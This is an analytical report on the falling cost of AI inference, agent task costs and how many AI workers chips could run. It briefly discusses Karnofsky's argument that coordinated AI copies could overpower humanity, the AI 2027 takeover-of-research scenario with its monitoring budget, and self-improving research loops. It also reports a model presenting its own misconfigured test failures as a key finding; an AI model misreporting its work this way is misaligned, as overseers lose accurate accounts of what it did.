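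Research therefore seems to be the main cause, but production influences research. Sales help pay for it, just as growing sales of solar panels paid for better factories and company laboratories. Developers also learn where a model fails from how customers use it, and engineers who run a busy service have more reason to remove small inefficiencies. Production affects cost more directly through batching, since a service with few users cannot fill its batches. That saving depends on how many people are using the model at the moment, not on the total number of tokens it has produced, and it largely stops growing once the batches are full.

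In the short run, however, a rush to deploy agents could slow the fall in prices. A developer with too few chips may move some from research experiments to serving customers, which would delay the next cheaper model.

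## Why the cost of a finished task falls more slowly than the price of a token

A company that gives work to an AI agent pays for tokens, so the cost of a finished task depends on the price of a token, the number of tokens in each attempt and the number of attempts needed to succeed. The bill can therefore rise even as token prices fall, if agents use more tokens or people give them harder work.

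### Zhu's price index

Zhu tried to measure the price of both a token and a completed task. The price data cover 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly recovered from archived web pages. Statistical agencies usually track software prices by following the same product over time. AI prices measured this way fall by only 7% a year, but the method misses most of the progress because better models tend to enter the market at about the same price as the ones they surpass.

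To adjust for quality, Zhu gave each of 782 models a single capability score, estimated from results on 64 benchmarks, and then fitted

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

where β measures how much more a more capable model costs. The month effects trace the price of a constant level of capability. They fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms, which is the 40% annual decline reported earlier.

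That decline came entirely from rising capability, not from lower posted prices. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms, but their capability gains were worth 0.58 a year by the regression's estimate. Half of the total decline came in just two months, February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, although a 17% drop is within the margin of error.

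The decline is sensitive to β, so removing the six suspect benchmarks slowed it by changing the estimated distances between models, even though their order stayed the same. In the version that takes the capability scores at face value, β fell from 1.00 to 0.48, so the same improvement in capability counted for about half as much. Depending on how Zhu handled measurement error, prices fell by 40% to 59% a year with all the benchmarks and by 29% to 32% without the suspect ones. In two of the three versions without them, the margin of error includes a decline of zero.

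In the first version of the paper, from August 2026, Zhu reported that prices fell by 0.10 a year for the same model and 0.73 after adjusting for quality, but that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used so many more tokens. In the November revision, Zhu withdrew the finding about completed tasks and lowered the other two figures, mainly by dropping August, the only month with prices from live pages instead of archived ones.

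Zhu calculated the price of a task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis had counted those tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu applied the counts to every earlier month. Two of the three price series rise and one falls, but the margins of error on all three trends include zero. The explanation in the August version may still be right, but other evidence is needed to support it.

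### Why other estimates show a much faster fall

Roodman's 13-fold annual decline is 2.56 in natural logarithms, five times Zhu's main estimate. Roodman's focus on the cheapest adequate model can't fully explain the gap, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed capability level. The price per token of the cheapest model fell by 37% a year at one capability threshold and 57% at a higher one, compared with the 92% that a 13-fold decline implies.

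Roodman also measured the cost of an answer, which falls when a model needs fewer tokens. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell about threefold, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much as o4-mini's.

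The measured decline also depends on the period and weights chosen. Zhu's period starts in January 2025, after the price war of 2024. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found that weighting each model by its share of tokens raised the yearly decline from 7-fold to about 22-fold (from 1.94 to 3.07 in natural logarithms). That subset comes from a single marketplace, but the result suggests that buyers moved quickly to models that were good value.

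Even the cost of a correct answer falls at very different speeds on different sets of problems. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that the "cost of pass", the expected spending to get one correct answer, fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on another.

The cost of a fixed task can fall faster than the price of a token. But what people pay for actual work falls more slowly, or rises, because they give newer agents longer tasks and let them use more tokens on each one.

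### Why agents use so many tokens

*WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents for professional work, calculates the cost of an attempt from three kinds of tokens:

cost = new input × price of input + cached input × price of cached input + output × price of output

Output includes the model's reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens before a single action. The paper averages only over runs that finished without a technical error, but a buyer would usually pay for the tokens in the other runs too.

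An agent's input grows faster than its number of steps because the agent sends the model its whole history at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 1,000 more. The model reads 1.7 million tokens over 50 steps and almost 6 million over 100, about three and a half times as many for twice the steps. If new tokens cost $1 per million and cached ones a tenth of that, caching cuts the input cost for 100 steps from $5.95 to $0.69. But even with caching, the input for 100 steps costs about three times as much as the input for 50.

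Tool calls add steps and lengthen the history, especially when an agent opens a long web page or runs a test that prints an error log. Agents may also start over after a failure or run several attempts in parallel and keep the best one.

PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, describes a representative agent task as using 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens per attempt. The example below starts with those token counts. Its prices, success rates and later token counts are made up, and it leaves out caching.

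| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $4 | $2 |
| Price per million output tokens | $20 | $10 |
| Input tokens per attempt | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 12,000 | 36,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.48 | $0.72 |
| Chance of success | 60% | 80% |
| Average cost per finished task | $0.80 | $0.90 |

Token prices halve and the agent becomes more reliable, yet a finished task costs 12.5% more because each attempt uses three times as many tokens. If the buyer always runs three attempts in parallel, the bill rises to $2.16.

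The last row divides the cost of an attempt by the chance of success, which assumes that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first try. PitchBook points out that when a model misreads a task, it tends to misread it again. In the extreme case, an agent with an 80% success rate always solves the same 80% of tasks, and paying for more attempts at the rest never helps.

A model with more expensive tokens can also complete a task for less money. According to the newsletter The Signal, the research company AlphaSense tested models on 246 financial-analysis tasks in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 per million output tokens and Kimi K3 cost $15, but Sol did better work, and its total cost was about 13% lower because it used fewer tokens and took fewer steps.

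Businesses are already economising. The average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, according to data from the corporate spending platform Ramp (Fortune, 2026). Some of this 41% drop probably reflects a switch to cheaper models, since the most advanced models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45% in about a month. The heaviest 1% of spenders also cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, so total bills do not always rise.

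### The cost of the longest tasks

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether agents could do longer tasks only because more money was being spent on each one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years. Ord divided the cost of a task at the horizon by its length to get an hourly cost. This hourly cost stays the same if horizons and costs both triple every year, but it rises if costs grow faster than horizons, which makes the newest agents less competitive with people.

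Ord read these costs from a METR chart of time horizon against spending. Each model's horizon rises quickly at first and then levels off, so an hour of work is cheapest at one point on the curve. At that point, the cost ranged from $0.40 an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for an engineer.

Work cost far more per hour near the limit of what each model could do. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour and o3's to $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much (roughly $240 rather than $10). Models that could complete longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour.

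Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but it seems weaker than that. The chart covers only a few models, all now old, and METR estimated the prices of the most expensive ones from the prices of an earlier OpenAI model. Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date, which would have tested the claim directly.

Ord's method probably overstates costs too. METR's chart shows the horizon a model reaches under a given spending limit per task, and many tasks finish well below the limit. Suppose a model needs a $20 limit to reach a two-hour horizon, because a few hard tasks are expensive, but typically spends $2 on a two-hour task. Ord's method gives a cost of $10 an hour, when the typical cost is $1 an hour. The case that total spending on the longest tasks has risen is much stronger than the case that agents are getting more expensive relative to people.

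### How success falls with task length

An agent that fails more often on long tasks also needs more attempts. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, again measured in human working time. Its chance of success is then

2^(−L ÷ H)

where L is the length of the task and H is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks completes a quarter of four-hour tasks. This is what would happen if a task were a chain of steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole.

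Ord changed position after the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepts that the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. The chance of success becomes 2^(−(L ÷ H)^k), where k is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Setting k to 1 gives the original model.

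The difference is very large for long tasks. The table assumes a half-life of two hours and a cost of $5 per attempt for each hour of task length. It also assumes that retries are independent and that spotting a failure costs nothing. The last column uses the engineer cost of $120 an hour from METR's chart.

| Task length | Success, constant failure rate | Cost per success | Success, declining failure rate | Cost per success | Engineer |
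|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | $7 | 63% | $8 | $120 |
| 2 hours | 50% | $20 | 50% | $20 | $240 |
| 4 hours | 25% | $80 | 35% | $57 | $480 |
| 8 hours | 6% | $640 | 20% | $197 | $960 |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | $20,480 | 9% | $894 | $1,920 |

If an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task, using it for a 16-hour task costs more than ten times as much as hiring an engineer to do it, but less than half as much if the failure rate declines. Better reliability also saves less when the failure rate declines. Doubling the agent's half-life would then cut the cost of an eight-hour task by 42%, compared with 75% under a constant failure rate. Halving the price of tokens would cut the cost by 50% in either case.

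The revised model, however, predicts lower success on short tasks, which shortens the tasks agents can do at high reliability. An agent with a two-hour half-life could do tasks of about 100 seconds with 99% success under the original model, but only about 6 seconds under the revised one. A third curve, used by METR, fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the revised model's. Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can do at 99% reliability.

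### Whether high costs last

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that Ord had compared only models among the best available when they came out. That comparison leaves out how quickly each capability gets cheaper afterwards. Denain estimated very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because developers train later models to reason more concisely. If the first agent able to build a complex piece of software did it for $50,000, a 10-fold annual decline would bring the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

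On these figures, high costs delay the use of agents by a year or two at most. If a task costs ten times as much when an agent first manages it as an engineer would be paid to do it, the agent's cost would fall to the engineer's wage after 12 months at the faster rate and 17 months at the slower one.

Denain agreed with Ord that longer tasks often need more steps, and that each user has to pay for those steps again, whereas training is paid for once. The decline in cost may also slow, because very small models may be unable to act as general agents however well developers train them.

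Ord and Denain can both be right, since Ord describes the newest abilities and Denain describes what happens to them later. The number of agents depends heavily on whether buyers want the newest abilities or older ones. Programming customers on OpenRouter moved to newer models within weeks, so a forecast for coding agents should allow for rising token use per task. A company that automates a fixed routine, such as sorting invoices, can expect its cost per task to fall in a way closer to what Denain describes.

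### What OpenAI spends on its own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company's own research staff use coding agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

Across the research organisation as a whole, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days, or 24.8 hours, for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. If each researcher works five standard days a week, this averages about 0.74 concurrent agents per researcher over the whole week.

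These figures also give a rough minimum for the price of an hour of agent time. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% at least $600, average use is at least $940 a day. Dividing by 24.8 hours gives about $38 an hour, assuming the spending and the running time cover the same agents and working days.

By comparison, an agent writing 35 tokens a second at GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million would generate less than $4 of output tokens an hour. The rest of the cost presumably comes from reading context, generating text faster and using more expensive models. Counting only output tokens could therefore underestimate the cost of agents by a factor of about ten.

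OpenAI also used a model to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks with a known outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI does not report how long these interventions took, and the token bill excludes both that time and the time people spend reviewing finished work.

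The extra hours aren't a measure of extra research either. High-level planning still made up very little of what agents wrote, and researchers ran more experiments but also had much more computing power to run them on.

### When cheap work is not usable

Epoch AI tested whether agents could do its staff's work to the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports results for six models on five kinds of task, including graphic design and research planning. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would hand over a task only if a model met 100% of them.

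Some of the mistakes would have caused serious problems if missed. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. When asked to design a graphic, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart that didn't make its point clear, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style.

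*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. None met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. The tasks come from one small organisation, whose own staff graded the results, but the tasks require the open-ended judgment that most benchmarks leave out.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports similar results for freelance work. Fable 5 did best, matching a professional on 15.8% of commissioned projects, compared with 4.2% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. A buyer who paid for one attempt at every project would therefore pay for about six attempts per usable result, and would still have to check which attempts were usable.

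An output that meets 65% of the requirements can still save time, but someone has to find and fix the mistakes. The cost of a finished task may therefore fall suddenly when an agent becomes good enough to need no corrections. This has already happened with basic chart-making, one of Epoch AI's tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

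## How many workers the computing power used for training could run

Training a leading AI model occupies a huge number of chips for months, and those chips can run the model once training ends. A developer that trains the first model able to do a given job would therefore already have the hardware to run many copies of it. The developer could deploy these agents within weeks, but hiring and training the people needed to supervise them would take much longer.

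### Karnofsky's and Amodei's estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes. He imagines that around 2036 a company trains an AI system that can do more or less anything a person working remotely can do. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He uses this estimate to argue that so many AIs could overpower humanity if they coordinated against it, even if none was smarter than a person.

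The estimate assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running a copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky adapted both assumptions from a report on "biological anchors" by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used the human brain as a guide to how much computing advanced AI would need. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate with the same training run would reduce the number of copies to about 30 million. Karnofsky notes, however, that using all of the report's central assumptions would give more copies than his estimate.

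Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated fewer but faster copies in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated the estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances of it", each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei links this estimate to the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027 but doesn't show a calculation. The copies might have to wait for the physical world or the software they use to respond.

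### Deriving the number from a training run

A dense model uses all of its weights for every token, so with N weights it needs about 2N operations to generate one. In training, the model first predicts each token of the training text, which also takes about 2N operations. The chips then work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about 4N more. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and the same number of operations could generate

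6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

A model of any size trained on 30 trillion tokens could generate 90 trillion tokens with the number of operations used to train it, because model size cancels out of the calculation.

The number of workers this represents depends on how many tokens match a day of human work. Epoch AI gives figures of 240,000 tokens, based on the speed of human thought, and 0.8 to 8 million, based on GPT-5's work on software tasks. The table is based on these figures and 250 working days a year.

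| Tokens per working day | Tokens per working year | Worker-years from 90 trillion tokens | Workers at once, if training took three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 60 million | 1.5 million | 6 million |
| 800,000 | 200 million | 450,000 | 1.8 million |
| 8 million | 2 billion | 45,000 | 180,000 |

A worker-year is an amount of work, so the number of agents that can work at once also depends on how long the training run lasted. Chips that finish the training in three months can also generate the 90 trillion tokens in three months, which gives four times as many workers as the same training spread over a year. A developer that wants to finish training sooner needs more chips, and can then use them to run more agents.

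Karnofsky's estimate is far higher than any of these because it assumes a far longer training run. Someone who thinks 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day thinks about 8.3 tokens per second. If a copy thinks at that speed and needs 10^14 operations per second, a training run of 10^30 operations would cover about 28 quadrillion tokens, more than 900 times the 30 trillion assumed here.

Amodei's estimate is closer. A million copies running around the clock at ten times human speed would generate 7.2 trillion tokens a day. The chips used for a three-month training run on 30 trillion tokens could generate only about 1 trillion a day, enough for 140,000 such copies. Running even one million would take seven times as much computing power, or a model that needs less computing power to run for the amount of training it received.

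### What the simple calculation leaves out

Chips usually use less of their capacity when generating text than when training. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes that training reaches 40% of a chip's theoretical speed, while Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for generating text. On those figures, 1.5 million worker-years fall to between 190,000 and 1.1 million. Running the model at lower numerical precision than in training can recover some of the loss.

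Dean shows how memory limits the number of copies, using a model with 10 trillion weights and a hypothetical future chip with 17.8 terabytes of fast memory. The weights take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. With some memory reserved for other uses, 11 terabytes remain for the stored text of the sessions, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens each. Each time the copies generate one token each, the chip has to read all 16 terabytes of weights and stored text, which limits each copy to 45 tokens a second. A thousand chips could run 440,000 copies, but only 44,000 if each copy needed 200,000 tokens of stored text, which is plausible for an agent on a long task.

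Running copies faster also reduces total output. In Dean's other example, each copy of the model is spread over ten chips and serves only ten sessions. The sessions run 30 times as fast, at 1,350 tokens a second, but the thousand chips can support only 1,000 of them, and total output falls by about 93%. Having both millions of copies and 100 times human speed would therefore take much more hardware than either alone.

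The 90 trillion tokens include both those the model reads and those it writes. Agents that read 25 new tokens for every one they write would write about 3.5 trillion of them.

For a sparse model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, N is the number of weights in use, and the answer is still 3D. Counting all the weights when estimating the computation for training, but only those in use when estimating the computation for running the model, would exaggerate the number of workers 18-fold for DeepSeek's V3. A sparse model also has to keep its unused weights in memory, so its chips may generate text less efficiently than the formula implies.

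In reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learned from existing text, the model attempts tasks and the developer trains it to repeat what worked. The formula for training on a fixed text leaves out this stage. Dean guessed that such later training would take up 60% of a leading developer's training operations in 2026. If training on 30 trillion tokens of text is the other 40%, the total is 15ND operations. That is enough to generate 225 trillion tokens, or 3.75 million worker-years at 240,000 tokens a day. But reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at greater length, so more models may need millions of tokens to do a day's work.

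During reinforcement learning, the chips already spend much of their time running copies of the model on practice tasks, so switching them to real work may be easier than the contrast between training and inference suggests. However, the developer would no longer be using those chips to train its next model.

### Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers

Epoch AI estimated the daily output of the chips OpenAI was using for inference in September 2025, rather than those used for a training run. The chips performed 10^25 operations a day, enough to produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. Epoch AI also made an estimate from usage. ChatGPT was probably handling 4 billion messages a day. Assuming an average of 4,000 tokens per message and adding a quarter for outside software that used the model gave about 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.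 Google's models were processing about 35 trillion a day at around the same time.

If one GPT-5 token is worth one token of human thought, 19 trillion tokens a day is the output of about 80 million people, based on an estimate that people think at about 380 words a minute. A conversion based on software work gives a lower figure of 2.4 to 24 million workers, because GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Epoch AI's median of 7 million combines the two conversions.

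The conversion from computing power to workers depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would amount to. The software figures are more relevant to the long tasks buyers want agents to do. They also cover only tasks the model can do, and Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

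OpenAI had already reached Amodei's "millions" of copies if we count only tokens, since 19 trillion tokens a day is enough for about 2.6 million copies thinking at ten times human speed. But GPT-5 could not do the work Amodei had in mind, which includes carrying out tasks that last days or weeks without help.

Estimates based on the brain are much lower. If the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI's inference chips could match only about 100,000 brains running continuously, or about one-seventieth of 7 million. Epoch AI gives the gap as 500-fold, which doesn't fit its own figures. If each brain were counted as working only eight hours a day, the number would rise to about 350,000.

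The remaining gap comes from the number of operations per token of thought. At 10^15 operations per second and 8.3 tokens of thought per second, a brain performs about 1.2 × 10^14 operations per token. GPT-5 performs 100 to 600 billion, which is 200 to 1,200 times fewer. But the brain's operations also cover seeing, moving a body and learning, and the 10^15 figure is very uncertain. A brain-based estimate is useful for guessing how much computing power a machine might need to do everything a person can, but for an existing model it is better to measure how much the model uses.

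### The million copies in the *AI 2027* scenario

Dean wrote the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research. In the forecast's summary, the leading company is running about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. The detailed table for the same quarter lists 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens a second. The summary's figures imply about 2.6 times as many tokens in total.

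Even the table's version depends heavily on the story, in which the company builds its own inference chip and its best model shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion while advancing from human-level research to superintelligence. Dean calls the section on how the company divides its computing power a best guess and the section on chip production an informed forecast. The chip forecast has been fairly accurate so far. It expected a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold 20 million.

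The 600,000 copies would write about 22 trillion tokens a day, only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 in September 2025. The scenario is extreme because of its agents' abilities rather than the amount of text they produce.

Dean kept the share for research agents at 6% because running more of them would leave too little computing power for their experiments, which get 35%. Another 4% goes to monitoring, which is done by a model that needs a tenth of the computing power to run. It checks about half of everything the research agents and the models serving customers read and write. This should take only about 1% of the company's computing power, so either the 4% includes a generous margin or Dean raised the share for other reasons.

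### When agents work on AI research

Agents that do AI research could increase their own numbers. If they find how to halve the computing power each agent needs, the same chips can run twice as many agents, all of which can look for further reductions. Karnofsky describes this as a possible feedback loop leading to explosive growth. Starting the loop would not take an enormous number of agents, provided that they could do the same work as the leading developers' employees. Epoch AI estimates that these developers have on the order of 10,000 employees in total, so even 45,000 digital workers would outnumber them.

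The loop speeds up only if new savings don't become too hard to find. Suppose doubling efficiency doubles the number of agents, and twice as many agents do twice as much research in the same time. If the next doubling of efficiency requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three quarters as long. If it requires three times as much, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, which makes the condition stricter. A common simple model is

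research progress = labour^0.5 × computing power for experiments^0.5

Doubling the number of agents on a fixed supply of chips then speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.4. For efficiency to double faster each time, each doubling must therefore take less than 1.4 times as much research as the one before. Better algorithms might relax this limit by also reducing the computing power that experiments need.

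Observers disagree about what the growing use of AI in research means, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research. Some see it as a sign that full automation is coming, with a rapid acceleration that people may struggle to understand or control. Others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

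The best public evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

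The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

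METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. So although the public evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up is fairly good, outsiders mostly have to take METR's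 word that AI caused it.

If research speed doubled, and this cut the computing needed to run agents as well as raising benchmark scores, the number of agents of a given quality would grow about 27-fold a year instead of the roughly 8-fold projected earlier. The earlier projection assumed that better algorithms cut the computing each agent needs 3.2-fold a year, and doubling the pace would raise that to about 10-fold. At METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times the old pace, the number of agents would grow about 13-fold a year. These figures assume that the whole industry speeds up as much as Anthropic did, which METR did not show.

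### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Ajeya Cotra, whose report Karnofsky had used, now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers:

1. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If only software sped up, it must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
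2. Software improvements depend about equally on researchers' labour and on experiments. Without extra computing power for experiments, labour has to grow by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, AI may now be speeding up researchers about tenfold.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally estimate the speed-up at about twelvefold. Such reports are weak evidence, since people can easily misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI. In an earlier note, METR concluded from Anthropic's coding records only that AI had plausibly made researchers more than twice as productive, even though contributors were merging eight times as much code a day.

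Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that growth in computing power for experiments didn't speed up too. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments also use computing power. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has good reason to give them more chips. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45. Doubling progress therefore takes 3.5 times as much labour if computing power for experiments stays fixed, but only twice as much if both grow together. On this account, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50%.

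The argument depends on how much extra computing power Anthropic gave its researchers. Its spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year in 2026, so it could have afforded the increase. If Tadepalli is right, the feedback loop is weaker than METR's 80% figure implies, and it needs a growing supply of chips to continue. A shortage would then slow research as well as limit the number of agents.

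Experiments also need the same chips as agents, so a developer that wants faster research won't use its whole training cluster for agents. In the three-month example, running agents on all the chips would provide between 180,000 and 6 million workers. The 6% share in Dean's scenario would provide between 11,000 and 360,000.

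## How many agents the chips shipped through 2027 could run

The chips that train one leading model could run thousands to millions of workers. Li and Bye consider all the AI chips that manufacturers could build with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. They estimate that these chips could run 33 to 171 million concurrent agents using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro.

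### From memory to chips to agents

The estimate multiplies two numbers:

concurrent agents = GB300-equivalent chips × agents per chip

Because memory limits chip production, Li and Bye convert projected memory shipments into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips. They then multiply that number by how many sessions one GB300 can serve.

Li and Bye's result of 1.9 billion agents for DeepSeek corresponds to about 33 million GB300 chips, if they used a figure close to the 57.5 agents per chip that NVIDIA reports for this model. At 288 gigabytes per chip, they would have 9.5 billion gigabytes of memory. By comparison, Epoch AI counted 1.5 million GB300s in the world at the end of 2025.

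Chip orders are roughly in line with a total of 33 million chips. *Nvidia Says AI Chip Orders Could Hit At Least $1 Trillion* (Small, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive doubled an earlier projection of orders through 2027 to at least $1 trillion. Spread over 33 million chips, that is about $30,000 each, slightly more than an H100 cost in 2025. A GB300 costs more than an H100, but some of the memory also goes into other companies' chips.

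The table shows the steps of the estimate, from chips to working hours. The chip total and the number of agents per chip for the top models are calculated backwards from the published results.

| | Most capable models | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GB300-equivalent chips | 33 million | 33 million |
| Concurrent agents per chip | 1 to 5 | 57.5 |
| Concurrent agents | 33–171 million | 1.9 billion |
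| Full-time equivalents, in hours alone | 140–720 million | 8 billion |
| Concurrent agents on 20% of the chips | 7–34 million | 380 million |

Manufacturers could build these chips by the end of 2027, but Li and Bye note that data-centre construction could delay their use. Based on Nvidia's figures, the processors and their memory would draw about 31 gigawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. However, some of the memory will go into Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which the company expects to run agents more efficiently than the GB300.

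### How many agents fit on one chip

*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the test behind Nvidia's figure of 57.5. Each simulated agent works through a recorded coding session of up to 200 turns. The test doubles the number of agents until the service becomes too slow, then searches for the largest number the system can sustain. For Nvidia's result, three quarters of requests had to produce at least 30 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis also lists a slower level of 20 tokens a second, at which a chip could serve more agents.

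A chip can also run fewer agents when their sessions are longer. Requests in this test average about 27,000 input tokens. In the real coding sessions replayed for SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the median request had 88,000, and a tenth of requests exceeded 272,000. SemiAnalysis also ran 384 of these sessions at once on eight B300 chips, which are similar to the GB300. That is 48 sessions per chip, which suggests that 57.5 is the right order of magnitude even for long sessions, though the two tests don't require the same speed.

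DeepSeek V4 Pro needs little hardware per agent partly because it uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token. The most capable models need far more. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 *Epoch Brief*, gives a range of 30 to 60 million concurrent agents for Claude Fable 5, or one or two per chip. A Fable 5 agent therefore takes about 30 to 60 times as much hardware as a DeepSeek agent.

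The total depends more on which models people use than on the number of chips. A tenth of the hardware could support 190 million agents if it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is more than the highest estimate for running top models on all of the hardware. Forecasts of billions of agents therefore depend on most agents using cheap models.

The estimate also excludes improvements in model efficiency. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 3.2 a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, the same chips could run about 4.3 times as many agents of today's top quality by the end of 2027. That would be 140 to 730 million concurrent agents, or more than half a billion full-time equivalents even at the low end.

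### What equal hours leave out

Counting one concurrent agent as 4.2 full-time employees (168 hours ÷ 40) assumes that an hour of agent time is worth an hour of human time.

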